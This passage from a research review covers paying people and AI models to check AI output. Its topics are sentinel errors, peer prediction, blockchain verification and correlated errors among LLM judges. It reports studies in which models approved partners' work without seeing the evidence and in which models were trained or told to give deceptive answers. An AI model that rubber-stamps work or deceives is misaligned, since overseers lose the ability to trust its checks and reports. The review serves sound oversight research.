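Here *μ* describes how much workers value different amounts of money, *μ*⁻¹ is its inverse, and *A* is a constant that depends on the level of effort. For workers who care only about average pay, the bound is *A*·log(1/*p*). This grows slowly but without limit as the AI improves, doubling when the AI's error rate *p* falls from 10% to 1%. When pay is proportional to the number of correct answers, the bound is *A*/*p*, which rises tenfold for the same improvement.

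The proof has four steps:

1. The average payment depends only on *x*, the probability that a submitted answer is right.
2. Extra effort raises *x* in proportion to *p*. To make effort worthwhile, the payment must therefore rise with *x* at a rate of at least some constant divided by *p*.
3. At a given level of effort, the remaining error probability 1 − *x* is also proportional to *p*. The required rate of increase is therefore at least *A*/(1 − *x*).
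4. Adding up these increases as *x* approaches 1 gives the logarithm.

The last step assumes that one payment rule has to work at every error rate. A platform that knows *p* can fit the rule to it and pay less, as Bohren and Kravitz's website did by bundling images. If the AI errs 1% of the time, the platform can hand out batches of 100 tasks and pay about $82 for each batch returned without mistakes. Checkers then find half of the errors, and the platform pays about 50 cents per task instead of $49.75. If the AI errs 10% of the time, batches of ten with a bonus of about $8 cost nearly the same per task.

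However, the platform has to know whether all 100 answers are right. A typical batch contains a single AI error, and a supervisor who doesn't know where it is has to redo most of the batch to find it. Bundling therefore saves money on rewards but makes supervision expensive.

A supervision tree does not solve the problem either if everyone in it sees the AI's suggestions. A worker and a superior who both overlook an AI error submit the same wrong answer, so their mistakes are no longer independent, as the theorem of de Alfaro and colleagues requires. On two-way questions, a worker who corrects an error gains only if the superior corrects it too. If the superior catches a share *w* of the AI's errors, the worker's best choice in this model is

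*e* = (*pC/k*)(2*w* − 1),

where *C* is the penalty and *k* the number of tasks per worker. With a 1% AI error rate and five tasks each, a penalty of $500 makes everyone catch every error. With a penalty of $475, workers directly below the supervisor catch 95%, and those on the next three levels catch 86%, 67% and 33%. From the fifth level down, everyone approves everything, because a worker whose superior misses most errors is more likely to lose money by correcting one. The platform could prevent this unravelling by hiding the AI's suggestions from everyone above the bottom level, but the penalty would still have to grow as the AI improved.

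### Planting errors

Sentinel tasks, on which the platform knows that the AI's suggestion is wrong, remove the dependence on *p*. In the scheme of Yin and colleagues, each task has a probability *ρ* of being a sentinel. A checker who gives the right answer to a sentinel earns a bonus *b*, and all other tasks earn a flat rate. More effort now raises the expected bonus at the rate *ρb*, so in the simple model a checker who cares about average pay chooses

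*e* = *ρb*.

If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is $10, effort is 0.5. The platform pays an average of 0.05 × $10 × 0.5 = 25 cents in bonuses per task, whether the AI errs 10% of the time or 0.1%. A checker who approves everything earns no bonus.

This also makes the better AI worth having again. In the example with losses of $2,000, a $20 bonus would make checkers find every error for $1 per task, plus flat pay and the cost of preparing the sentinels.

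As with direct checks, a larger reward can make up for fewer sentinels, so a $50 bonus on 1% of tasks works as well as a $10 bonus on 5%. Fewer sentinels leave more time for useful work but make pay depend more on luck.

Yin and colleagues also ask how much effort a platform should pay for when it wants to estimate an average from the labels, such as the share of voters who approve of a speech. For a given set of tasks, the precision of the estimate depends on the number of tasks sent to checkers multiplied by *e*, the share of errors they find. Each task costs *w*₀ + *e*², where *w*₀ is the flat pay and *e*² is the expected bonus. The platform gets the most precision for its money at *e* = √*w*₀. With flat pay of 25 cents, checkers find half of the errors and the platform spends as much on bonuses as on flat pay.

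Finding half of the errors is enough here because the platform can correct for the rest statistically. If it knows that checkers find half of the errors, it gives each correction double weight. This makes the average right but leaves the missed errors in the individual labels. A platform that needs every label to be right, for example when people review medical advice, would have to pay checkers for more effort.

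The best plan also sends people more of the tasks on which the AI's predictions are likely to be far off. Yin and colleagues tested it on a dataset about protein structure and a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, from which they estimated how many Americans approved of Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's post-election messages. They compared the sentinel scheme with three standard methods that paid workers enough for an effort of 0.8. To reach the same precision, the sentinel scheme needed about 80% less money on the survey and about 70% less on the proteins.

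These savings are large, but the workers were simulated and behaved as the model predicts. The platform could also choose how much effort to pay for under the sentinel scheme, while under the other methods it had to pay for an effort level of 0.8. The results held up when the simulated workers responded to bonuses only 25% to 75% as strongly as the platform expected, which suggests that they can withstand some error in the platform's estimates. The simulations do not show how real people respond to planted errors.

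### Recognising sentinels and reversing answers

Like golden questions, sentinels fail if workers can recognise them. Suppose a worker can spot four out of five sentinels at a glance. Only about 1% of the tasks that look ordinary are then sentinels, so with a $10 bonus the worker's effort on those tasks falls from 0.5 to about 0.1. The worker still gets about 82% of the sentinels right, so the platform concludes that its checkers are doing well when they are missing nine in ten of the AI's real errors.

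Yin and colleagues suggest two ways to make natural sentinels. The platform can alter a correct AI suggestion, for example by shifting the box drawn around an object. This is easy to do on a large scale, but the altered suggestions may not resemble real AI mistakes. For numerical answers, a careful worker may accept a small change, and even a careless worker may notice a large one. Alternatively, the platform can reuse real AI mistakes that people have corrected. These look natural, but they are limited in number and include only mistakes that somebody noticed. A newer AI may also make different mistakes.

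Imperfect disguises do less harm when finding an error takes most of the work and fixing it is easy. In proofreading, for instance, a worker has to read the text to find even a planted error. The incentive also weakens gradually. If workers think an ordinary task is 80% as likely to be a sentinel as it really is, their effort falls from 0.5 to 0.4. When Yin and colleagues simulated this case, the sentinel scheme still did better than the other methods.

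A more basic problem is that the model only lets workers accept the AI's answer or find and correct a real error. When a question has only two possible answers, workers could also reverse every suggestion without reading anything. They would get every sentinel right and earn an average of 50 cents per task for no effort, while a worker who honestly finds half of the errors earns 25 cents and puts in effort worth half of that. The reversed answers would be wrong on nearly all ordinary tasks. To prevent this, the platform also needs to include golden questions on which the AI's suggestion is right and withhold bonuses from workers who change those answers.

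Even honest workers sometimes change a right answer to a wrong one, and this matters more as the AI improves. If the AI errs 1% of the time, and a checker corrects half of its errors but wrongly overrules 2% of its correct answers, the error rate after checking is about 2.5%. The platform would get better labels without paying for checks.

### When full effort does not find every error

Yin and colleagues assume that a checker who makes a full effort finds every error, that all workers are alike, and that the platform knows how effort affects accuracy. None of these assumptions holds for the annotator with school-level chemistry.

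Suppose that she can find at most 40% of the AI's errors, so that *q(e)* = 0.4*e*. Effort brings her fewer bonuses than it brings an able checker, so she also chooses to make less of it. With 5% sentinels, the results are:

| Bonus per sentinel | Errors an able checker finds | Errors she finds | Average bonus she earns per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 50% | 8% | 4 cents |
| $20 | 100% | 16% | 16 cents |
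| $50 | 100% | 40% | $1.00 |

A $50 bonus can bring her to full effort, but the platform then pays her a dollar per task to find 40% of the errors. An able checker could find all of them for the same pay. Her results on the sentinels show how many errors she misses, but not whether she could do better. At the $20 bonus, she finds as many as an able checker would for a bonus of about $3.

The checker's lack of knowledge matters even more if AI stops making the easy mistakes first as it improves, because only experts can find the errors that remain.

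### The verifier's dilemma

Blockchains have a similar problem. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep without a central authority. Participants called provers submit work to it, such as a claim to have trained a machine learning model as agreed, and others called verifiers check the work. Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024), in *It Takes Two*, describe the *verifier's dilemma*:

- If the system deters cheating, no rational prover cheats.
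- If nobody cheats and checking has a cost, verifiers do best to report "success" without checking.
- If nobody checks, the system no longer deters cheating.

They turn this into a theorem. Suppose that verifiers report either "success" or "fail", that a check of honest work always shows success, and that checking has a cost. Then no payment scheme has a Nash equilibrium in which provers are always honest and verifiers always check. This is because, if provers are always honest, a verifier who checks will always report "success". A verifier who reports "success" without checking gets the same pay and avoids the cost, so checking cannot be the best choice.

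In Yin and colleagues' model, the AI's error rate is fixed and checkers respond to it. Here the provers also respond to the verifiers, so good checking removes the errors that made checking worthwhile. The two sides can still reach an equilibrium in which provers cheat at random and verifiers check at random. If a check costs $1 and catching a cheat earns $1,000, verifiers are indifferent about checking when 0.1% of the work is fraudulent. With less fraud they would stop checking, and cheating would become profitable again. A larger reward lowers this rate but cannot bring it to zero.

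The usual remedy is again to plant errors or other marks, which blockchain researchers call flags or attention challenges, so that verifiers have something to find even when every prover is honest. But a fully decentralised blockchain has no trusted party to judge whether the verifiers' reports are right. Zhao and colleagues therefore combine flags with peer prediction, paying each verifier according to how their report compares with other verifiers' reports.

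In their numerical example, verifiers check the training of a machine learning model, which consists of many stages. Half of the stages contain one of two kinds of flag, and a verifier notices each flag half the time. With the cost of checking one stage as the unit, some of the payments are:

| A verifier reports | Another verifier reports | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | +2.10 |
| Honest | A flag | −7.16 |
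| A flag | Honest | −1.54 |
| A flag | The same flag | +6.47 |

When no prover cheats and the other verifiers check and report honestly, a verifier who does the same gains an average of 0.28 per stage after costs, while one who always reports "honest" without checking loses 0.22. These incentives hold as long as provers cheat on fewer than 4.5% of stages.

As usual in peer prediction, there is also an uninformative equilibrium, in which all verifiers report "honest" without checking and each earns 2.10. Zhao and colleagues prove that their scheme tolerates a small share of dishonest verifiers, but that tolerance does not protect the scheme if all the verifiers are lazy. A labelling platform has an easier task because its supervisor knows where the planted errors are and can pay checkers directly for finding them.

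### Workers who choose whether to use AI

So far, the AI has always made the first attempt, but many professionals can choose to do a task themselves, accept an AI's output without checking it, or check the output. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice for workers who differ in how efficiently they do the task themselves (*β*) and how good they are at finding AI errors (*α*). A worker who finds an error redoes the task.

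In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. Success is worth 8 units to the worker and failure costs 6. The employer has more at stake, with 14 for success and −12 for failure, and bears 30% of the worker's effort cost. Doing the task by hand costs the worker 5(1 − *β*), and a verification effort of *s* costs *s*. The probability of finding an AI error is

1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*).

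If the worker hands the task to the AI without checking its output, the chance of success falls by ten percentage points, which costs the worker 0.1 × 14 = 1.4 units on average. Doing so is worthwhile only if doing the task by hand costs more than that, which is true when *β* is below 0.72. Workers with a higher *β* use the AI only if they are good enough at finding its errors.

The following figures come from putting a fairly efficient worker, with *β* = 0.75, into these formulas:

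| Ability to find errors (*α*) | Worker's choice | Share of AI errors found | Success rate | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | Works by hand | – | 75% | 7.1 |
| 0.26 | Uses AI and checks | 23% | 71% | 6.3 |
| 0.50 | Uses AI and checks | 44% | 77% | 7.6 |
| 1.00 | Uses AI and checks | 61% | 81% | 8.7 |

The switch happens at an *α* of about 0.25. A worker just above that point gains almost nothing by using the AI (0.02 units at 0.26), because the time saved barely makes up for the extra failures. The employer loses about 0.9 units, because it cares more than the worker does about failures and less about the worker's time. In the example, Huang and colleagues count workers as qualified if their value is at least 6.4, so this small difference in ability turns a qualified worker into an unqualified one, even though the worker is neither lazy nor mistaken about the AI. The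 AI makes such a worker more valuable to the employer only when *α* is above about 0.38.

AI also widens the gap in value between slow workers. A worker with *β* = 0.2 is worth 6.3 without AI, just below the cutoff. With AI, such a worker is worth 8.1 if they are good at finding errors (*α* = 1), but only 4.9 if they are very poor at it, because they then approve everything.

A better AI can leave the employer worse off here too. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, a worker who hands over the task unchecked loses only 0.7 units through extra failures. A worker with *β* = 0.8 and almost no ability to find errors then stops working by hand, and their value to the employer falls from 7.2 to 6.2.

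Huang and colleagues compare several remedies. If equal improvements in either skill cost the same, training workers to find errors is usually a cheaper way to reach the cutoff than training them to do the task faster. Giving workers a larger share of the benefit from success helps some but not others. If the employer can observe how much workers verify, paying directly for verification leads more of them to check and reduces the range of abilities for which AI does harm. But a labelling platform usually cannot observe effort, and a worker can keep a document open for ten minutes without reading it. With sentinels, the platform can instead reward workers for the errors they find, which are harder to fake.

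Huang and colleagues chose the numbers to make the thresholds visible, so the exact values matter less than the mechanism. The sudden switch depends on assuming that the benefit of using AI is proportional to how often the worker uses it. When they add a cost that rises faster than use, workers near the threshold delegate only some tasks and the switch is more gradual, but some workers still become less valuable. In slides about the work, Huang and colleagues add that the model leaves out learning and the loss of skills over time.

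The paper also shows how to estimate the abilities from real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician got every finding right in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 when using the AI. The AI alone got 14 cases right. The clinician took about a third less time per case with the AI. This fits the idea that people give up some accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be due to chance.

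### How well people check AI answers

In these models, people work harder when they are paid more, and so find more errors. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested how well people judge AI answers on subjects they know little about. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always correct.

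In the first study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first guessed the answer, then questioned an OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked, typically spending about seven minutes per question. When asked directly beforehand, the chatbot had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues randomly assigned half the participants to see AI-written arguments for both answers before the conversation. Within each half, they told a random half that they could earn a £6 bonus.

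| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before the conversation | 55% |
| Participants after the conversation | 71% |
| – without the two arguments | 69% |
| – with the two arguments | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

The participants did significantly worse than if they had always accepted the AI's original answer. They ended up with the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions the AI had got wrong, but with a wrong answer on about 100 of the 576 it had got right. Checkers who spoil correct answers are therefore a real concern, and Yin and colleagues' model leaves them out.

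Some of the 72 successes owed little to careful checking. In 20, the chatbot supported the right answer during the conversation, though it had got it wrong earlier. In 40 others, participants caught the chatbot contradicting itself or worked out the answer by asking in different ways. An AI that makes its mistakes consistently would be harder to catch this way.

The two arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. They seemed to help when the AI was wrong, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

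Telling participants about the bonus had no significant effect on their accuracy or on how much they trusted the AI. This is only weak evidence about pay for correct answers, because participants could earn the bonus only if an AI that imitated their way of questioning the chatbot improved its accuracy by at least ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Everyone was eligible, whether or not they knew about the bonus, but nobody earned it. The best participant's method raised the AI's accuracy from 75% to 84.9%.

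In the second study, 106 British freelancers had more time and better resources. Each answered 48 questions on similar subjects over several weeks. For each question, they saw an answer written by GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI. A randomly chosen half also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up. This group got 73% of the questions right and the others 74%, which was not a significant difference.

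Participants in the first wave earned a flat $17.50 per question, and those in the second wave also received $15 for each correct answer. Participants without the research suggestions were 74% accurate in both waves. After their research, participants in both waves were on average more confident in the AI's answers, even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people gained confidence whenever they could confirm any one of the AI's claims.

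The comparison between waves is weak evidence about pay, because the researchers also changed the instructions and did not assign people to waves at random. The bonus was also a weaker incentive than it looks, because someone who accepted every AI answer would already earn $11.25 of the $15 on average. Finding every error would add only $3.75 per question. Still, the result fits Beck and colleagues' study, in which a performance bonus also had no consistent effect.

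Another ten people researched the same questions on the web without seeing the AI's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the wider spread may be luck, or seeing the AI's answer first may help weak checkers and hold back strong ones. Making people commit to an answer beforehand is probably not enough to prevent this, since participants in both studies stated their own view before they saw the AI's. But they had not yet done any research, so they had little reason to trust their own answer over the AI's.

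## AI models as workers and reviewers

Developers increasingly use language models to judge the output of other models, as Hossain, Yousefi and Lim note in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of the incentive model still applies, with the score in place of wages and fines and computation in place of effort.

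Some difficulties with human workers don't arise with AI models. A model cannot turn down the job or leave without paying a penalty, so a large penalty costs the developer nothing. Effort and accuracy trade off only if training discourages computation, for example by deducting points for long answers. Otherwise, even a small penalty favours the lowest error rate the model can reach.

That rate still has a limit. A common training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the average. If the model gets every attempt wrong, all the scores are equal and it learns nothing from the task. A larger reward for success would not help within that training run, just as it would not help the annotator with school-level chemistry. A larger model or better training data may help.

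*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that mechanism design, the branch of economics behind these schemes, takes an agent's goals as given and arranges payments around them, whereas training shapes the goals themselves. The trained model also has to remain honest when nobody is scoring it, so a proof that honesty earns the highest score does not show that training will produce an honest model.

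### Rewards that teach models to approve

*PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) shows how a badly chosen reward can undermine checking between models. Two copies of a 27-billion-parameter model each solve a task and then accept or reject the other's work, ten times in a row. They are allowed to accept only after receiving the complete log of the other's work. But a log usually has 3,000 to 17,000 characters, and the two can exchange only about 1,000, so they should always reject.

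After each round, the models receive 10 points for every verdict that matches the quality of the work. The work is right 87% of the time, so accepting it unseen earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting it unseen earns 1.3. The models remember this feedback from round to round. Without further training, both accepted the work without consulting the log in 65% of rounds.

An extra penalty for accepting bad work helps only if it is large enough. Suppose a right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one costs 1, and accepting bad work costs a further *λ*. If the other model is right with probability *p*, accepting without evidence pays whenever *λ* is below

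(4*p* − 2)/(1 − *p*).

This is about 11 when *p* is 87% and 196 when it is 99%. As with people who check AI suggestions, the incentive has to grow as the work gets better.

Luo and colleagues instead reward verdicts according to the evidence behind them. A model loses 1 point for accepting work without the log and none for rejecting it. Once the log has arrived, the model gains 1 point for a right verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one. After training on this reward, both models accepted work without the log in only 1% of rounds on new tasks, with no detectable decline in their own work. When the logs could get through, the share of verdicts that accepted work after receiving the log rose from 40.5% to 50.5%, so the models had not simply learned to reject everything.

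The method requires software that can tell whether the evidence has arrived and, during training, whether the work was right. It also gives the model only a weak incentive to read the log carefully. A model that accepted everything once it had the log would average 0.74 points when its partner is right 87% of the time, and 0.98 if the partner were right 99% of the time. Perfect checking would average 1 point.

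### Scoring answers by what they predict

Developers can also train models on answers that nobody can verify. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* adapts peer prediction for this purpose. The models that answer the questions are called participants, and a separate model, the expert, makes predictions about their answers. To score one participant, the source, against another, the target:

1. Both answer the same question independently.
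2. The expert estimates how probable the target's exact answer is.
3. The expert sees the source's answer and makes the estimate again.
4. The source's score is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

If the source's answer raises the probability from 20% to 60%, the source scores 1.10. If a misleading answer lowers the probability to 10%, the source scores −0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's scores are averaged. The expert uses three earlier questions to learn how the two participants tend to answer, and it never judges whether an answer is right.

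The main theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs about how the answers are related. Under this assumption, honest answers and honest forecasts form a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher expected score. When everyone is honest, a source's expected score equals the mutual information between its answer and the target's. Changing the answer cannot increase that information, so the source cannot raise its expected score by lying.

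The theorem covers whether a model reports its answer honestly, not whether the answer is accurate. It takes the model's answer as given, so it does not address whether the model will reason carefully or rely on a signal that takes little effort to obtain. As in other forms of peer prediction, participants who all disguised their answers with the same reversible rule would score as well as honest ones, provided the expert knew the rule.

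A second theorem allows beliefs to differ, provided that they come from the same population and do not differ too much. Honesty is then within *ε* of the best possible score, with probability 1 − *δ*, if the numbers of participants and experts are each at least

(16*B/ε*)·ln(*B/ε* + *a/δ*).

Here *a* is the number of possible answers, and *B* limits both how far beliefs differ and how much one answer can reveal about another. With *B* = 2, *ε* = 0.1, *δ* = 5% and four possible answers, the theorem requires about 1,470 participants and as many experts. For free text of up to about 1,000 characters, it requires about 1.6 million of each. Smaller groups may do well in practice, but the theorem gives no guarantee for the handful of models in the experiments.

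### Results on accuracy

For the training experiment, the researchers collected 37,079 questions with known answers from 85 fields and used those answers only to measure accuracy. They first trained a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy.

To repair the damage, the researchers had four copies of Llama answer questions, with one told to deceive. An expert model with 0.135 billion parameters provided the scores. The damaged model then trained on 120,000 pairs of answers, learning to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. This restored most of the lost accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also built pairs from marks that a model judge gave each answer directly. Training on these pairs restored less accuracy, whether the judge had 0.135 billion parameters or 7 billion, about 50 times as many as the expert.

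The result is impressive for such a small expert, but three of the four participants were honest copies of the original model. Most of the high-scoring answers probably came from these copies, so the damaged model may largely have learned to imitate the original model. The same training had little effect on an undamaged Llama. The experiment therefore shows that peer prediction can undo deceptive training, but not that it can improve a model's answers beyond their original quality.

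Another test measured how closely scores for individual answers tracked whether the answers were correct. The participants were four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters:

| Size of expert or judge (billion parameters) | Correlation with correctness, peer prediction | Correlation with correctness, model judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.36 | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
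| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low, so the differences between methods matter more than the absolute values. Peer prediction did best with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. With the two largest experts, correct answers tended to score slightly lower than wrong ones. A developer who has a judge about as capable as the participants would do better to ask the judge directly.

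The correlation between scores and accuracy also varied by subject. When the researchers averaged scores by field, the correlation was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and 0.33 elsewhere. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge.

### Results on honesty

Other experiments measured how well the scores distinguish honest answers from deceptive ones. The researchers told the same model to answer truthfully in some runs and to give false but convincing answers in others. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction became more reliable as the size gap widened, and still worked when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the expert.

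The researchers explain this pattern by comparing the expert to a juror. A juror who can work out the answer alone learns little from a witness. A weaker juror depends on the witness, so an honest witness helps more and a deceptive one does more harm.

The pattern is not perfectly regular. When the participants were 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, the honest answer outscored the deceptive one on 79% of questions with a 0.36-billion-parameter expert and on 80% with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert. The figure fell to 44% with a 3-billion-parameter expert, below the 50% expected by chance, but was 74% with a 7-billion-parameter expert from the same family.

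Honest models were also easier to identify from their scores when there were more participants, and groups of experts generally did better than their best single member. But the results depended on how many participants were honest. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest models scored higher than deceptive ones when one participant was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. With a 0.36-billion-parameter expert, honest models still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were.

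### When models make the same mistakes

Models do not have to collude to agree on wrong answers, because they often make the same mistakes independently. This undermines the supervision tree, whose theorem assumes that workers and their superiors err independently. Suppose that a worker and a checker both get a share *e* of two-way questions wrong, and that their errors have correlation *ρ*. The checker then repeats one of the worker's mistakes with probability

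*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

With an error rate of 8%, this gives:

| Error correlation | Shared mistakes per 1,000 questions | Worker's mistakes that go unpunished |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 21 | 26% |
| 0.56 | 48 | 60% |

In the last row, the penalty discourages accuracy. If the worker corrects a typical mistake, its chance of disagreeing with the checker rises from 40% to 60%. The penalty has this effect whenever the correlation is above about 0.46, and a larger penalty makes the problem worse.

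The last row is close to what Hossain and colleagues measured for three leading models from different companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each model correctly picked the better of two replies in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made mistakes together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Using models from different companies did not help much, since across six leading models the correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google.

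More judges therefore add less information than their number suggests. With *n* judges and an average error correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent judges is

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

In the main test, Hossain and colleagues obtained ten judges by giving each of five small models two different prompts. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.21, so the ten together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

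Combining strong and weak models helps more, because the correlation between their errors was only 0.07. Adding five small models to the six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a weak model is a poor choice as the only checker. At the average error rates in the study, a small model would repeat about 43% of a leading model's mistakes, slightly less than the 48% for a leading model from another company. But it would wrongly penalise about a third of the leading model's correct answers, compared with 6% for the other leading model.

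Studies of other tasks have also found that models share errors:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first set and 42% on the second. Random choices would have matched 33% and 13% of the time.
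- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. For human forecasters, the usual range is 0.1 to 0.3.
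- *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a different kind of AI judge, even when it used more capable versions of both.

Better models may make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agree more often on wrong answers, even when they come from different companies and have different designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend and also finds that model judges favour models similar to themselves.

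Some of these shared errors may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same error. This matters most for accurate models, which make few real errors. Hossain and colleagues found that reversing up to 10% of the reference answers barely changed the correlation, but they tested this with the small models, which made many more errors.

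The supervisor can measure shared errors on a set of trusted examples before letting models check each other. This is easier than with people because copies of the same model have the same error rate on the same kind of task, so testing one copy is enough. But for the same reason, a tree made of copies of one model cannot correct that model's consistent mistakes.

### People who copy AI answers

Shared AI errors can also enter work that people are supposed to do. Workers on a platform that wants human opinions may submit AI answers instead, and a multiple-choice label has no writing style that could reveal this. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) uses peer prediction to find workers who copy AI answers. It cites an estimate that as many as 40% of workers on Mechanical Turk used language models in a text summarisation task.

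Copying answers from an AI takes little effort, and ordinary peer prediction can reward workers for it, just as it can reward them for agreeing on the basis of a reply's length. The platform therefore also uses an AI to label the questions, and corrects for chance agreement separately within each group of questions that the AI labelled the same way.

Suppose the AI labels a group of comments "toxic", but only 60% of them are. If Ana and Ben each judge 90% of the comments correctly, they match on 82% of them and would match on 51% by chance, so Ana's average score per comment is the difference, 0.31. If both copy the AI, they match on every comment, but they would also match on 100% by chance, so both score zero. If only Ana copies, she also averages zero.

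In practice, an AI may give different answers when asked again, and workers may use a different model from the one used for the adjustment. Zhang and colleagues found that some agreement among AI labels remained after the adjustment, even when it used the same model as the cheaters. But people still agreed with one another more than AI labels agreed with people or with other AI labels. This is enough to discourage workers from simply copying the AI or guessing on some questions. This result does not cover a worker who combines their own answer with the AI's, for example by reporting "toxic" if either answer is "toxic".

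Zhang and colleagues tested the method on real labels from people, after replacing up to 20% of the workers with simulated ones who copied GPT-4. They also added up to 20% who guessed and up to 20% who mostly gave the commonest answer. The results show how often a randomly chosen genuine worker outscored a randomly chosen cheater:

| Task | Adjusted for AI labels | Ordinary chance correction |
|---|---|---|
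| Hatefulness | 85% | 84% |
| Offensiveness | 94% | 92% |
| Toxicity | 91% | 89% |
| Choosing the better chatbot reply | 85% | 70% |

The adjustment made a large difference only for chatbot replies, where the three other methods tested reached 65% to 70%. It was also more stable on that task. The cutoff for its worst tenth of trials was 77%, compared with 40% to 45% for the other methods.

The platform needs AI labels for only some of the questions. Labelling half of them was usually enough to beat the ordinary correction, and sometimes a fifth was enough. If the platform doesn't know which AI the workers might be using, it can calculate the score with several models and keep the lowest score.

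Even so, some genuine workers scored below the average cheater, so a low score justifies a closer look but does not prove cheating. The simulation also treated all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated. The method's use of human judgement as the standard is a more lasting limitation. Zhang and colleagues warn that if AI becomes much better than people at a task, the method could reward workers for sharing human mistakes.

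### Checking machines in two rounds

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies rewards and penalties to computers that run language models for customers. A provider could save money by secretly running a smaller or less precise model than the customer paid for, so other computers in the network rerun the calculation. Checking costs only about 1% as much as producing the answer, because the checkers already have the finished text and can process it all at once instead of generating it word by word.

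Every computer puts down a deposit. A randomly chosen committee checks the work and votes on it, and the provider loses money if most members reject it. The provider can then ask a larger committee to check again. If the second committee accepts the work, the provider gets the penalty back and the members who first rejected it pay a fine. Otherwise, the provider pays for the second round.

Wang and colleagues assume that most verifiers in the network are honest, but not that every committee has an honest majority. If 40% of the verifiers in a large network are dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 32% of the time, and a committee of 25 has one 15% of the time. Appeals therefore favour honest providers, who can expect the second committee to clear them, while the cost of losing discourages dishonest providers from appealing.

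A provider has no reason to appeal when the first committee wrongly accepts its work, so any single honest verifier can submit a cryptographic proof of the error. To discourage verifiers from voting without checking, the system requires them to submit randomly chosen intermediate results and doesn't indicate whether a job is original work or a check. In tests with deliberate cheating, the system caught more than 99% of verifiers who skipped the calculation and of providers who used a less precise model.

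Appeals are practical here because checks are easy to repeat and the correct result is well defined, apart from small rounding differences between machines. The system establishes only that the promised model produced the answer, so if that model is wrong about a drug interaction, for example, every honest verifier will reproduce the mistake and approve the answer.
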